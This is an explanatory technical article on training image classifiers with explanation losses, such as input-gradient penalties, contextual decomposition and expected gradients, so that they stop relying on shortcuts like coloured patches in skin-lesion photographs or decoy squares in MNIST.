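# Explanation losses and built-in explanations for aligning image classifiers with human reasoning

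## Image classifiers, shortcuts and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixels and returns a label. Explanation supervision is a family of methods for training such a network on both labels and human guidance about which parts of a picture should determine the label. Researchers developed these methods because a network can return the right label for reasons that no person would accept.

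*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), of which 19,372 were benign and 2,282 malignant. Coloured patches, such as sticking plasters, appear in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these photographs to detect skin cancer learns to use a patch as evidence that the lesion is benign. The patch is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task.

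Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images held back from the same collection. Here that doesn't expose the shortcut, because the test images contain the same patches, also only beside benign lesions. The rule "patch, therefore benign" is correct for all of the roughly 9,700 patched images in the collection, so a network that follows it gains test accuracy. The same network would call a melanoma benign if it had a patch beside it, but the test set has no such case.

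In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan reproduced the problem on a small scale. They added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits, with one colour for each digit. A network trained on these images scored 99.6% on test images with the same colour code and 46.1% when the colours were random. A second network, trained with random colours from the start, scored 98.1% on both, so the network that relied on the square scored slightly higher on the ordinary test.

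Bang and colleagues place this work within AI alignment, which they define broadly as consistency between a model's behaviour and human expectations. Much writing on alignment is about the goals an autonomous agent might pursue. A lesion classifier has no such goals and takes no actions of its own, so the only thing to align is its basis for assigning a label.

### Training and its blind spot

A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each image, it computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities. The classification loss measures how bad those probabilities are. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Each training step computes how a small change in each weight would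 affect the average loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

The loss depends only on the probabilities and the labels, so two networks that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one uses the lesion and the other uses the patch. A developer needs other information about the networks to tell them apart.

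### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it mattered to a prediction, according to a particular method. These methods differ a good deal.

The simplest saliency map uses the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

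A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the input, so it can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, the gradient can be almost zero for an image patch that has already made a network nearly certain of its classification.

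Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, often an all-black image, and adds up gradients along the straight path between them:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero along the second half. The attribution is the average gradient, ½, multiplied by the distance, 2, which gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output at the image and its output at the baseline. The method needs between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network, compared with one for the input gradient. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever its role, because its distance from the baseline is zero.

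Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the picture various patterns occur. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such stack and average, over each feature map Aₖ, the gradient of the class score. This gives a weight αₖ for the importance of that feature map to the class. The saliency map is then

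Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

with the ReLU discarding cells that count against the class. In VGG-16, a widely used network, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the image. It shows roughly where the evidence lies and loses the fine detail.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each. The network did well on further images from the same source but reached only 82% on its final test, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Adding images of male nurses and female doctors, while keeping the number of images per class the same, raised accuracy to 90% on a more balanced test set.

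### Putting the explanation into the loss

New data is a good cure where it exists. The ISIC collection has no malignant lesions with patches to add, and throwing out every patched image would cost half of the benign ones. Explanation supervision keeps the images and changes the objective:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · D(e(f, x), m)

The first term is the classification loss for network f on image x with label y. The second is the explanation loss. The explanation method e produces a saliency map or other scores from the network. The human target m specifies what the explanation should be, often as an annotation mask that marks which pixels should or should not matter. The distance D measures the disagreement between the explanation and the target, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of that disagreement. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

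Each part can be chosen in different ways. The explanation method must be differentiable so that training can adjust the weights to improve the explanation. For the skin images, Rieger and colleagues set the target importance of each patch to zero and used the absolute difference as the distance. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compare a loss on the saliency outside a mask with one that matches the whole map to the mask, testing five values of λ from 0.05 to 1 for each. In *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) include an optional third term that rewards general properties of an explanation, such as sparseness, and needs no human target. They also list names used for this work, including explanation-guided learning, attention supervision and explanation alignment.

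Rieger and colleagues note that the approach requires correct guidance and an explanation method that accurately shows what the network relies on. Wrong or biased guidance produces a wrong or biased model, just as bad labels do. The second condition is harder to check, because the added term affects what the network relies on only through the explanation.

The idea is older than deep learning for images. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people who were labelling film reviews as positive or negative to highlight the phrases that justified the label. They made contrast examples v from each review x, each by deleting one highlighted phrase, and required a linear classifier with weights w to be more confident about the original than about the contrast by at least a margin μ. For a positive review, the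 condition is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, with some slack for noisy cases. With 1,600 training reviews, the largest number they tried, adding the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators and increased it even more for the fourth.

In a linear classifier, w·x − w·v is exactly what the deleted phrase contributed to the score, so training on altered examples is equivalent to constraining the explanation. This equivalence doesn't hold in a deep network, so researchers have to choose between the two approaches. Donahue and Grauman (2011) applied rationales to images in *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*. Their annotators either marked the region that had most influenced the label or named the visual attributes that mattered, and the system converted both kinds of answer into synthetic contrast examples.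 They tested the method on scene types and judgments of human attractiveness, where labels are partly a matter of opinion.

### Building the explanation into the network

The alternative to a new loss term is a new architecture, in which the prediction has to pass through something a person can inspect. The original class activation map, which Grad-CAM generalises, is a simple case. The network averages each of its last feature maps over the whole grid, multiplies each average by a class weight and adds the results to get the class score. Because the order of the sums can be swapped, the score is also the average, over all grid cells, of the weighted sum of the feature maps at each cell. These weighted sums form the class activation map, and since they are terms of the score itself, no separate method has to estimate them.

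The method works only on networks of that form, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that converting VGG-16 raised its error by about three percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The explanation is also exact only for grid cells, not for regions of the image. Cells in late layers draw on large areas of the image, as *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) points out, so a cell over the lesion may owe part of its value to a patch next to it. Even an exact explanation may show that the network used the patch, and human guidance is then still necessary to change that.

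### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider relevant. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well it shows what the network's output depends on. Suppose a network labels a lesion benign because of a blue patch. A saliency map that highlights the patch is faithful but implausible, and one that highlights the lesion is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation loss rewards the lesion map whether or not the network has stopped using the patch. Dembinsky and colleagues found that explanations of trained networks can have one property without the other.

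Checking plausibility requires only a mask, whereas checking faithfulness requires changing the image and measuring how the output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, measured how the score changed, and compared the resulting maps with saliency maps. The rank correlation was between 0.168 and 0.220 for three earlier methods and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is still weak agreement. It is also unclear how far to trust the maps made by covering patches. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an image with altered or removed pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. They concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty network from a faulty explanation method.

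### Measuring overlap with a mask

Most papers score plausibility by one of three measures, all of which compare a saliency map with an annotation mask or a box around the object.

Intersection over union is computed by keeping the pixels of the saliency map above some threshold, then dividing the area this region shares with the mask by the total area the two cover. A score of 1 means the region and mask are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. If the mask covers a whole bird, a map that highlights only the beak scores low, even if the beak is enough to identify the bird.

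*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest point of the map lies on the object. The score is the share of hits. Because only the brightest point matters, a map can score well without covering the whole object, but the game is easy when objects are large and central. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO photographs.

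The share of saliency inside the mask is the saliency within the mask or box divided by the total saliency. *Score-CAM* (2019) calls it the energy-based pointing game, and Dembinsky and colleagues call it importance mass. It needs no threshold, but it depends on the size of the object, since a uniform map scores 0.4 when the mask fills 40% of the picture.

In the coloured-square experiment, Bang and colleagues found that the brightest point of the input-gradient map fell on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained with random colours, and in 4.8% for the one trained with the colour code. Mean intersection over union was 0.294 and 0.087, respectively. Even the network with no shortcut to use scored below 0.3, so these scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. A low score is not necessarily a fault either. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a leaf receives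 credit along with the butterfly, and such context can be legitimate evidence.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Overlap measures score a classifier's explanation, so researchers also need a test of its behaviour. The most common one is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

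Bird type and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, usually one where the background suggests the wrong bird type. The test set shows each bird type equally often on land and on water, so it has enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network that reached 97.3% average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, but only 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

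Waterbirds suits explanation supervision because the original bird photographs come with pixel-level outlines, which serve as annotation masks. Sagawa and colleagues offer a strong alternative that uses no masks. They trained networks to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and with early stopping they reached 86.0% accuracy in that group. Their method requires a group label for every training image, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three of the species labelled as waterbirds in the dataset are landbirds, an error that affects worst-group scores.

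## Penalising input gradients in regions marked irrelevant

One explanation loss uses the input gradient as the explanation and pushes it towards zero wherever a person has marked the image as irrelevant. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced this method, and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) calls it the seminal approach.

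Ross and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma actually raises the risk, but hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, so those patients did well in the records. More records of the same kind would repeat the pattern. Ross and colleagues wanted to train a network on such a dataset while specifying which rule it should not learn.

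### The loss and its three terms

Suppose there are N training images, each with D pixel values, and K classes. The network gives image n a probability ŷₙₖ of belonging to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The human guidance is an annotation matrix A, with one row per image and one column per pixel value. The entry Aₙd is 1 if pixel d should be irrelevant to the label of image n, and 0 otherwise, so each row is the annotation mask of one image. The loss is

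L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term, which Ross and colleagues call "right answers", is the usual cross-entropy. The second, "right reasons", is the explanation loss. It squares the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to each marked pixel and adds up the results. The last term adds the squares of all the network's weights θ, a standard way to discourage large weights. An image without a mask has a row of zeros in A and contributes nothing to the second term, so a developer can annotate only some of the images.

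Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients in the relevant regions instead, because a good network should often have small gradients there too. The gradient is large for images near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image would change the predicted class, and small for images that clearly belong to their class. The right gradient for an irrelevant pixel is zero, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be for a relevant one.

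The penalty leaves the network free to use anything that nobody has marked, including a second shortcut. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, saw signs of this when they applied the penalty to the coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs. In the retrained network's saliency map, they noticed a possible shortcut they had not known about, the dark corners of some photographs.

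Ross and colleagues also considered deleting the marked pixels, but preferred a penalty because human masks can be imprecise and the model can still use a penalised pixel if it turns out to matter. Replacing the pixels would require choosing new values, and that choice depends on the kind of data. They gave each image its own mask because a feature can be relevant in one image and irrelevant in another.

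They chose the summed log probabilities mostly for empirical reasons. Penalising the gradient of the log probability worked better than penalising the gradient of the probability. Summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

### A classifier with two inputs

Take a logistic classifier that tells two digits apart. Its input x₁ measures a stroke of the digit, and x₂ measures the shade of a decoy, a mark that somebody has added to the image. In the training data both inputs are +1 for the first digit and −1 for the second. The probability of the first digit is

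p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

The summed log probability is log p + log(1 − p). The derivative of log p with respect to x₂ is w₂(1 − p), and that of log(1 − p) is −w₂p, so the derivative of the sum is w₂(1 − 2p). If the mask marks the decoy as irrelevant, the explanation loss for this image is therefore λ₁w₂²(1 − 2p)².

A classifier with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3 relies mainly on the decoy, while one with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0 ignores it. For a training image of the first digit, both give p = 0.982 and a cross-entropy of 0.018, so the classification loss doesn't favour either. The penalised derivative is −2.9 for the first classifier, which adds 8.4λ₁ to its loss, and zero for the second. On a test image of the first digit with the wrong decoy (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1), the first classifier gives p = 0.12 and gets the digit wrong, while the second still gives p = 0.982.

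If p stays fixed, the slope of the penalty with respect to w₂ is 2λ₁w₂(1 − 2p)². This has the same sign as w₂, so gradient descent on the penalty moves w₂ towards zero. Minimising the cross-entropy meanwhile raises w₁, because the classifier still has to fit the labels. The effect is like a weight penalty on the decoy alone, whose strength grows with the classifier's confidence. The factor (1 − 2p)² is 0.93 at p = 0.982 but only 0.04 at p = 0.6.

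At p = 0.5 the factor is zero, so the penalty is zero whatever the value of w₂. If both weights are 2 and the digit and the decoy disagree, their contributions cancel and p is 0.5. The penalty on this image then does nothing to reduce w₂, even though the decoy counts as much as the digit. With ten classes, the penalty is also zero when the network gives them all equal probability. A classifier can therefore also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident, for instance by shrinking w₁, and only the cross-entropy term counteracts this.

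The formula also suggests why the sum works well. At p = 0.982, the derivative of the sum has size 0.96w₂, while the derivatives of the probability itself, w₂p(1 − p), and of the predicted class's log probability, w₂(1 − p), are both about 0.018w₂. Training makes a network confident about most of its training images, so a penalty on either of these smaller derivatives would shrink as training went on.

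In the example, the decoy has a single weight, and once that weight is zero the decoy has no influence on the output for any image. In a deep network, however, the gradient differs from image to image, and the loss constrains it only at the training images. Ghitu and colleagues argue that the gradient is an unreliable signal, because even in a small convolutional network an imperceptible change to the irrelevant pixels can alter it drastically. They say the method then needs a heavy penalty on all the weights, which smooths the network but also hinders it from learning the relevant features. They instead penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each image.

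### Choosing λ when the validation data share the shortcut

Developers usually set a coefficient such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation images held back from the training data. If those images also contain the shortcut, a network that uses it will score well, and the procedure will favour a λ₁ that is too small.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation loss have roughly equal magnitudes. In their plot of test accuracy against λ₁, accuracy is highest when the two terms are of similar size at the start of training, and it changes little if they differ by a factor of ten. For most of their experiments, this meant λ₁ = 1,000. The rule's main advantage is that it requires no data free of the shortcut, but without such data, following it doesn't show that the network has stopped using the shortcut.

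When λ₁ is much larger, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing. This can happen because, as in the two-input example, a classifier that always outputs p = 0.5 has zero explanation loss. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a related failure on a problem with two inputs. When the gradient penalty far outweighed the cross-entropy, training produced a distorted decision boundary, with zero gradients in areas near the edge of the training data.

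### The cost of differentiating a gradient

Ordinary training runs the network forwards to compute the loss, then backwards to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The explanation loss itself contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient. To train on this loss, the software runs the network forwards and backwards to compute the input gradient, then differentiates that whole calculation with respect to the weights. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes this as ordinary training of a network twice as deep, whose second half is the backward pass of the original.

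Etmann counts how often each method has to apply a layer's linear operation, normally the slowest part of the computation. For a network with L layers, ordinary training needs 2L − 1 such operations. Adding a penalty on the gradient of the classification loss raises this to 4L − 1, because the loss and the penalty can share intermediate results. The loss in *Right for the Right Reasons* penalises a different gradient and needs 5L − 2. With four layers, it needs 18 operations, compared with 7 for ordinary training.

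Measured increases in time and memory are close to this. Rieger and colleagues trained a network with four layers of weights on small images of digits. One pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without the penalty and 11.2 seconds with it, and peak memory use rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes. With the much larger VGG-16, they had to cut the batch (the set of images processed in one training step) to 16 because of limited memory.

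ReLU networks raise a further difficulty because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere. Etmann shows that the penalty still varies with the weights, so training can reduce it. The penalty jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps. For large networks, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) replaces the second differentiation with a considerably faster approximation. The approximation computes the direction of the input gradient, holds it fixed and measures how the loss changes over a small step in that direction.

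Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the underlying technique in 1991 as double backpropagation. They penalised the gradient of the classification loss with respect to every input, so that small changes to an input would have little effect on the loss, and found that networks trained this way did better on new data. Ross shows in the 2018 thesis that the newer loss becomes almost exactly theirs if the mask covers the entire image and the log probability of the correct class replaces the sum over classes. *Right for the Right Reasons* applies the penalty only in regions a person has marked irrelevant, so it discourages reliance on a particular shortcut rather than favouring smooth functions in general.

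### Decoy MNIST

To test the method, Ross and colleagues built a dataset with a known shortcut from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They placed a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25y for digit y, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, so a zero came with a white square and a nine with one that was almost black. In the test images, the shades were random.

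Their network had two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units. On ordinary MNIST it reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test set. On Decoy MNIST it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test set. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something about the digits as well as the squares. The input gradients showed that the network relied on the squares. For example, when it classified one test image of a seven as a three, they highlighted the square in the corner. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares in A and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

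Two other groups repeated the experiment with convolutional networks, and Friedrich and colleagues also built a version with clothing images from Fashion-MNIST.

| Experiment | Test accuracy without penalty | With penalty | Same network, no decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, digits | 55% | about 96% | 96% |
| Rieger and colleagues, digits | 60.1% | 99.0% | not reported |
| Friedrich and colleagues, digits | 78.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
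| Friedrich and colleagues, clothing | 58.3% | 89.4% | 89.1% |

The gain in accuracy depends on which regions the masks mark as irrelevant. Friedrich and colleagues found that arbitrary masks for the digits raised accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for correct masks. Masks that covered only part of each square still raised it by 19.6 points. In another test, they trained a network without the penalty for 50 passes through the data, until it relied heavily on the squares, and then switched the penalty on. Accuracy fell sharply and then recovered, so the method can repair a network that has already learned a shortcut.

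These results are strong evidence that the penalty can change what a network relies on, because the test images make the shortcut useless. But Decoy MNIST is an easy case, because the squares never overlap the digits and painting the corners black would remove the shortcut just as well. On the skin-lesion photographs, the same penalty made Rieger and colleagues' classifier worse. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best accuracy on images with randomised shortcuts, and even with that advantage, their gradient-based explanation losses raised this accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average.

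### How many masks the method needs

Ross and colleagues studied the number of masks using an artificial task in which they knew every rule that would work. Each image was 5 by 5 pixels, and each pixel had one of four colours. In the first class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the second class, neither condition held. A network could therefore classify every image correctly from the corners alone or from the top row alone.

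Without guidance, the network learned the corner rule regardless of its starting weights. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. Over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks, however, the network used a mixture of the two rules, so a penalty that is too weak or covers too few images may reduce reliance on a shortcut without ending it.

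A complete switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, when they were scattered at random through training, but 50 were enough when every batch included some of them. Random scattering required more because 50 images were just 0.2% of the dataset, so fewer than half of the 256-image batches would have contained a mask. The remaining steps would have used only the classification loss. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues likewise found that a few dozen masks were enough.

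Masks can also reduce the number of labelled images a network needs. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The top-row rule may be harder to learn, since three different colours can appear in 24 arrangements and four matching corners in only four.

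### Finding another explanation without masks

Penalising gradients in this way requires knowing which pixels to mark. For cases where nobody knows, Ross and colleagues propose find-another-explanation, a procedure that trains a series of networks to reach their answers in different ways.

The first network trains normally, with A set to zero. The procedure then computes its input gradients on all the training images and marks every component whose magnitude is at least a fraction c of the largest. With c = 0.67, the usual setting, this selects between 2% and 5% of the components. A second network trains with these marks as its masks, so it has to rely on other components. The procedure adds the second network's largest gradients to the masks, trains a third network, and so on. It stops when accuracy drops or the explanations no longer change. An expert then inspects the networks and picks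 the one with the best reasons.

On the coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no useful features left, and it had low accuracy and noisy gradients. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits, although it was trained without annotations marking the squares. In some runs, the last networks in the series used the squares again.

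Ross and colleagues also tried data other than images. They combined measurements of tumour cells with four irrelevant measurements of iris flowers that happened to predict the label. An ordinary network's test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements. Later networks in the series had smaller gradients on those measurements and higher accuracy without them. The results were less clear on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. The words behind the predictions changed from one network to the next and mostly still made sense, but test accuracy was unstable.

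The procedure saves the work of drawing masks, but somebody still has to choose between the networks. Ross and colleagues had test images with random squares, so they could see that the second Decoy MNIST network was better. A developer with only the original data would have several networks with high accuracy and would need to judge them by their explanations.

Ross's thesis also describes a case where the procedure fails. Suppose the points of one class have two positive coordinates and those of the other have two negative ones. Either coordinate alone would separate the classes, but the first network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. Its gradients with respect to both coordinates are then large everywhere, so the procedure marks every input as irrelevant, and the next network gets a uniform penalty that does not push it towards a different boundary. To fix this, Ross trains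 the networks together and penalises the squared cosine similarity between their input gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. Two networks trained this way learned separate boundaries, each using one coordinate.

### Limits stated by the authors

Ross and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The first is that input gradients and masks both refer to individual inputs, and a single pixel means little to a person. Gradients over pixels can therefore be hard to interpret, and the mask A can be hard to specify. A mask works well when the shortcut is a square in a corner. If the shortcut were the digit's colour, there would be no region to mark, because the same pixels would carry both the colour and the shape.

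The other weakness is that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, so they miss some of what people mean by an important feature. Ross and colleagues still regard gradients as faithful to the network, but only as first-order explanations. A network's output can level off, as in the one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues, so removing a coloured patch could change a diagnosis even if the patch's gradient is almost zero.

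## Penalising feature contributions beyond the local gradient

A network can depend heavily on a decoy and still have almost no gradient there. Suppose a unit inside the network takes the shade x of a decoy, computes

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

and adds the result to a class score. At x = 0 the gradient of h is about 0.0009, and at x = 1 it is the same, yet moving x from 0 to 1 raises h by almost 1. If every training image has a decoy shade of 0 or 1, the gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* adds less than 0.001 to the loss of an image, even with λ₁ = 1,000. Training can also lower this penalty without reducing the network's reliance on the decoy, by making the step steeper. With 40 in place of 20, the gradient at x = 0 falls to 0.00000008.

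Several later methods avoid this problem. Some penalise a feature's total contribution to the output, and others penalise the effect of a larger change in the feature.

### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), penalises a score called contextual decomposition. The score divides the output of every layer into β, the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels, such as a coloured patch, and γ, the remainder.

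Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the rules for each type of layer. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant b, the bias. The weights apply to each part separately, and the bias is shared in proportion to the size of the results:

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

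If Wβ = 3, Wγ = 2 and b = −1, then β′ = 2.4 and γ′ = 1.6, which add up to the layer's output of 4. For a ReLU, the rules are

β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

After the last layer, β is the group's own contribution to each class score, and γ includes any effect the group has only in combination with other pixels.

The ReLU rule can also give a score of zero to a group that affects the unit's output. If β = −2 and γ = 5, the unit outputs 3, and the rule gives β′ = 0 and γ′ = 3. Without the group, the unit would have output 5, so the group lowered the output by 2.

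The training loss is

total loss = cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖β(xᵢ, S) − tᵢ,S‖₁

where S runs over the chosen pixel groups of image i, t is the importance a person thinks the group should have, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. For a patch, t is zero. Rieger and colleagues first put the scores on a probability scale with a softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities.

Computing β and γ takes about as long as one forward pass. Because the penalty contains no derivative, training needs only ordinary backpropagation, and a developer can freeze the early layers and skip their gradients. The saving depends on freezing those layers. When Rieger and colleagues trained every layer of a small network on Decoy MNIST, CDEP took about 50% more time and memory than the gradient penalty.

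### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on the skin-lesion photographs. They made the masks automatically, using software to divide each photograph into segments of similar colour and marking those whose average colour differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. They trained only the final fully connected layers of a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet.

The table gives two scores. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions that the network finds with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct.

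| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patched images removed from training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every score, but by a small margin. Removing the patched training images, which needs no explanation method, achieved about half the gain.

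The gradient penalty did much worse than no penalty, and Rieger and colleagues conclude that it impedes the learning of relevant features. Their evidence is weak because they could not tune the method properly. They had to use small batches because memory was limited, and a learning rate of 0.00001 because higher rates made the loss numerically invalid. They therefore did not search more widely.

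*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) later found the two methods about equal when training a smaller network from scratch on the same photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 55.9% without a penalty, 60.2% with the gradient penalty and 60.9% with CDEP. Both penalties improved accuracy on benign lesions without a patch, from 55.9% to 67.1% and 72.1% respectively. But accuracy on malignant lesions, which matters more in a cancer test, fell from 79.6% to 63.2% and 62.2%, so part of the improvement came from calling more unpatched lesions benign.

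Rieger and colleagues also noticed that the networks, both with and without CDEP, used a shortcut they had not penalised, the presence of a ruler or similar measure in the image. By a rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones show one, since doctors often add it when they suspect cancer.

### A shortcut with no region of its own

Rieger and colleagues built ColorMNIST to test reliance on a digit's colour, a shortcut that no mask can isolate. Each digit class has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are inverted in the test images. An ordinary network scored 0.2% on the test images, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it relied almost entirely on colour.

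CDEP can target this shortcut because it scores groups of pixels. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so Rieger and colleagues set the target importance of individual pixels to zero. Whatever a pixel contributes together with its neighbours goes into γ, which the loss does not penalise. To save time, they penalised only a sample of pixels in each batch, drawn from where digits usually appear.

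With CDEP, test accuracy rose to 31.0%, averaged over thirty runs. The gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Expected gradients, an attribution method described below, reached 10.0%, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. CDEP was therefore the only method that made the network rely more on shape, although the network still got more than two thirds of the digits wrong. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to grey would have solved the problem.

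On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is a separate square, the choice of method made little difference to accuracy, which was 97.2% with CDEP, 97.8% with expected gradients and 99.0% with the gradient penalty.

### Expected gradients and attribution priors

Integrated gradients would detect the step in the opening example, because the method covers the whole path from a baseline to the image. For training, however, it takes too many gradient computations, and someone has to choose the baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, solve both problems with expected gradients:

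attribution of pixel i = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here E is an average over baselines x′, drawn at random from the training images, and over positions α on the path, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to the output for the image minus the average output over the baselines.

In the opening example, suppose half the training images have shade 0 and half have shade 1. For an image with shade 1, the baselines with shade 0 each contribute the full change of almost 1, and those with shade 1 contribute nothing. The attribution is therefore about 0.5, more than 500 times the gradient.

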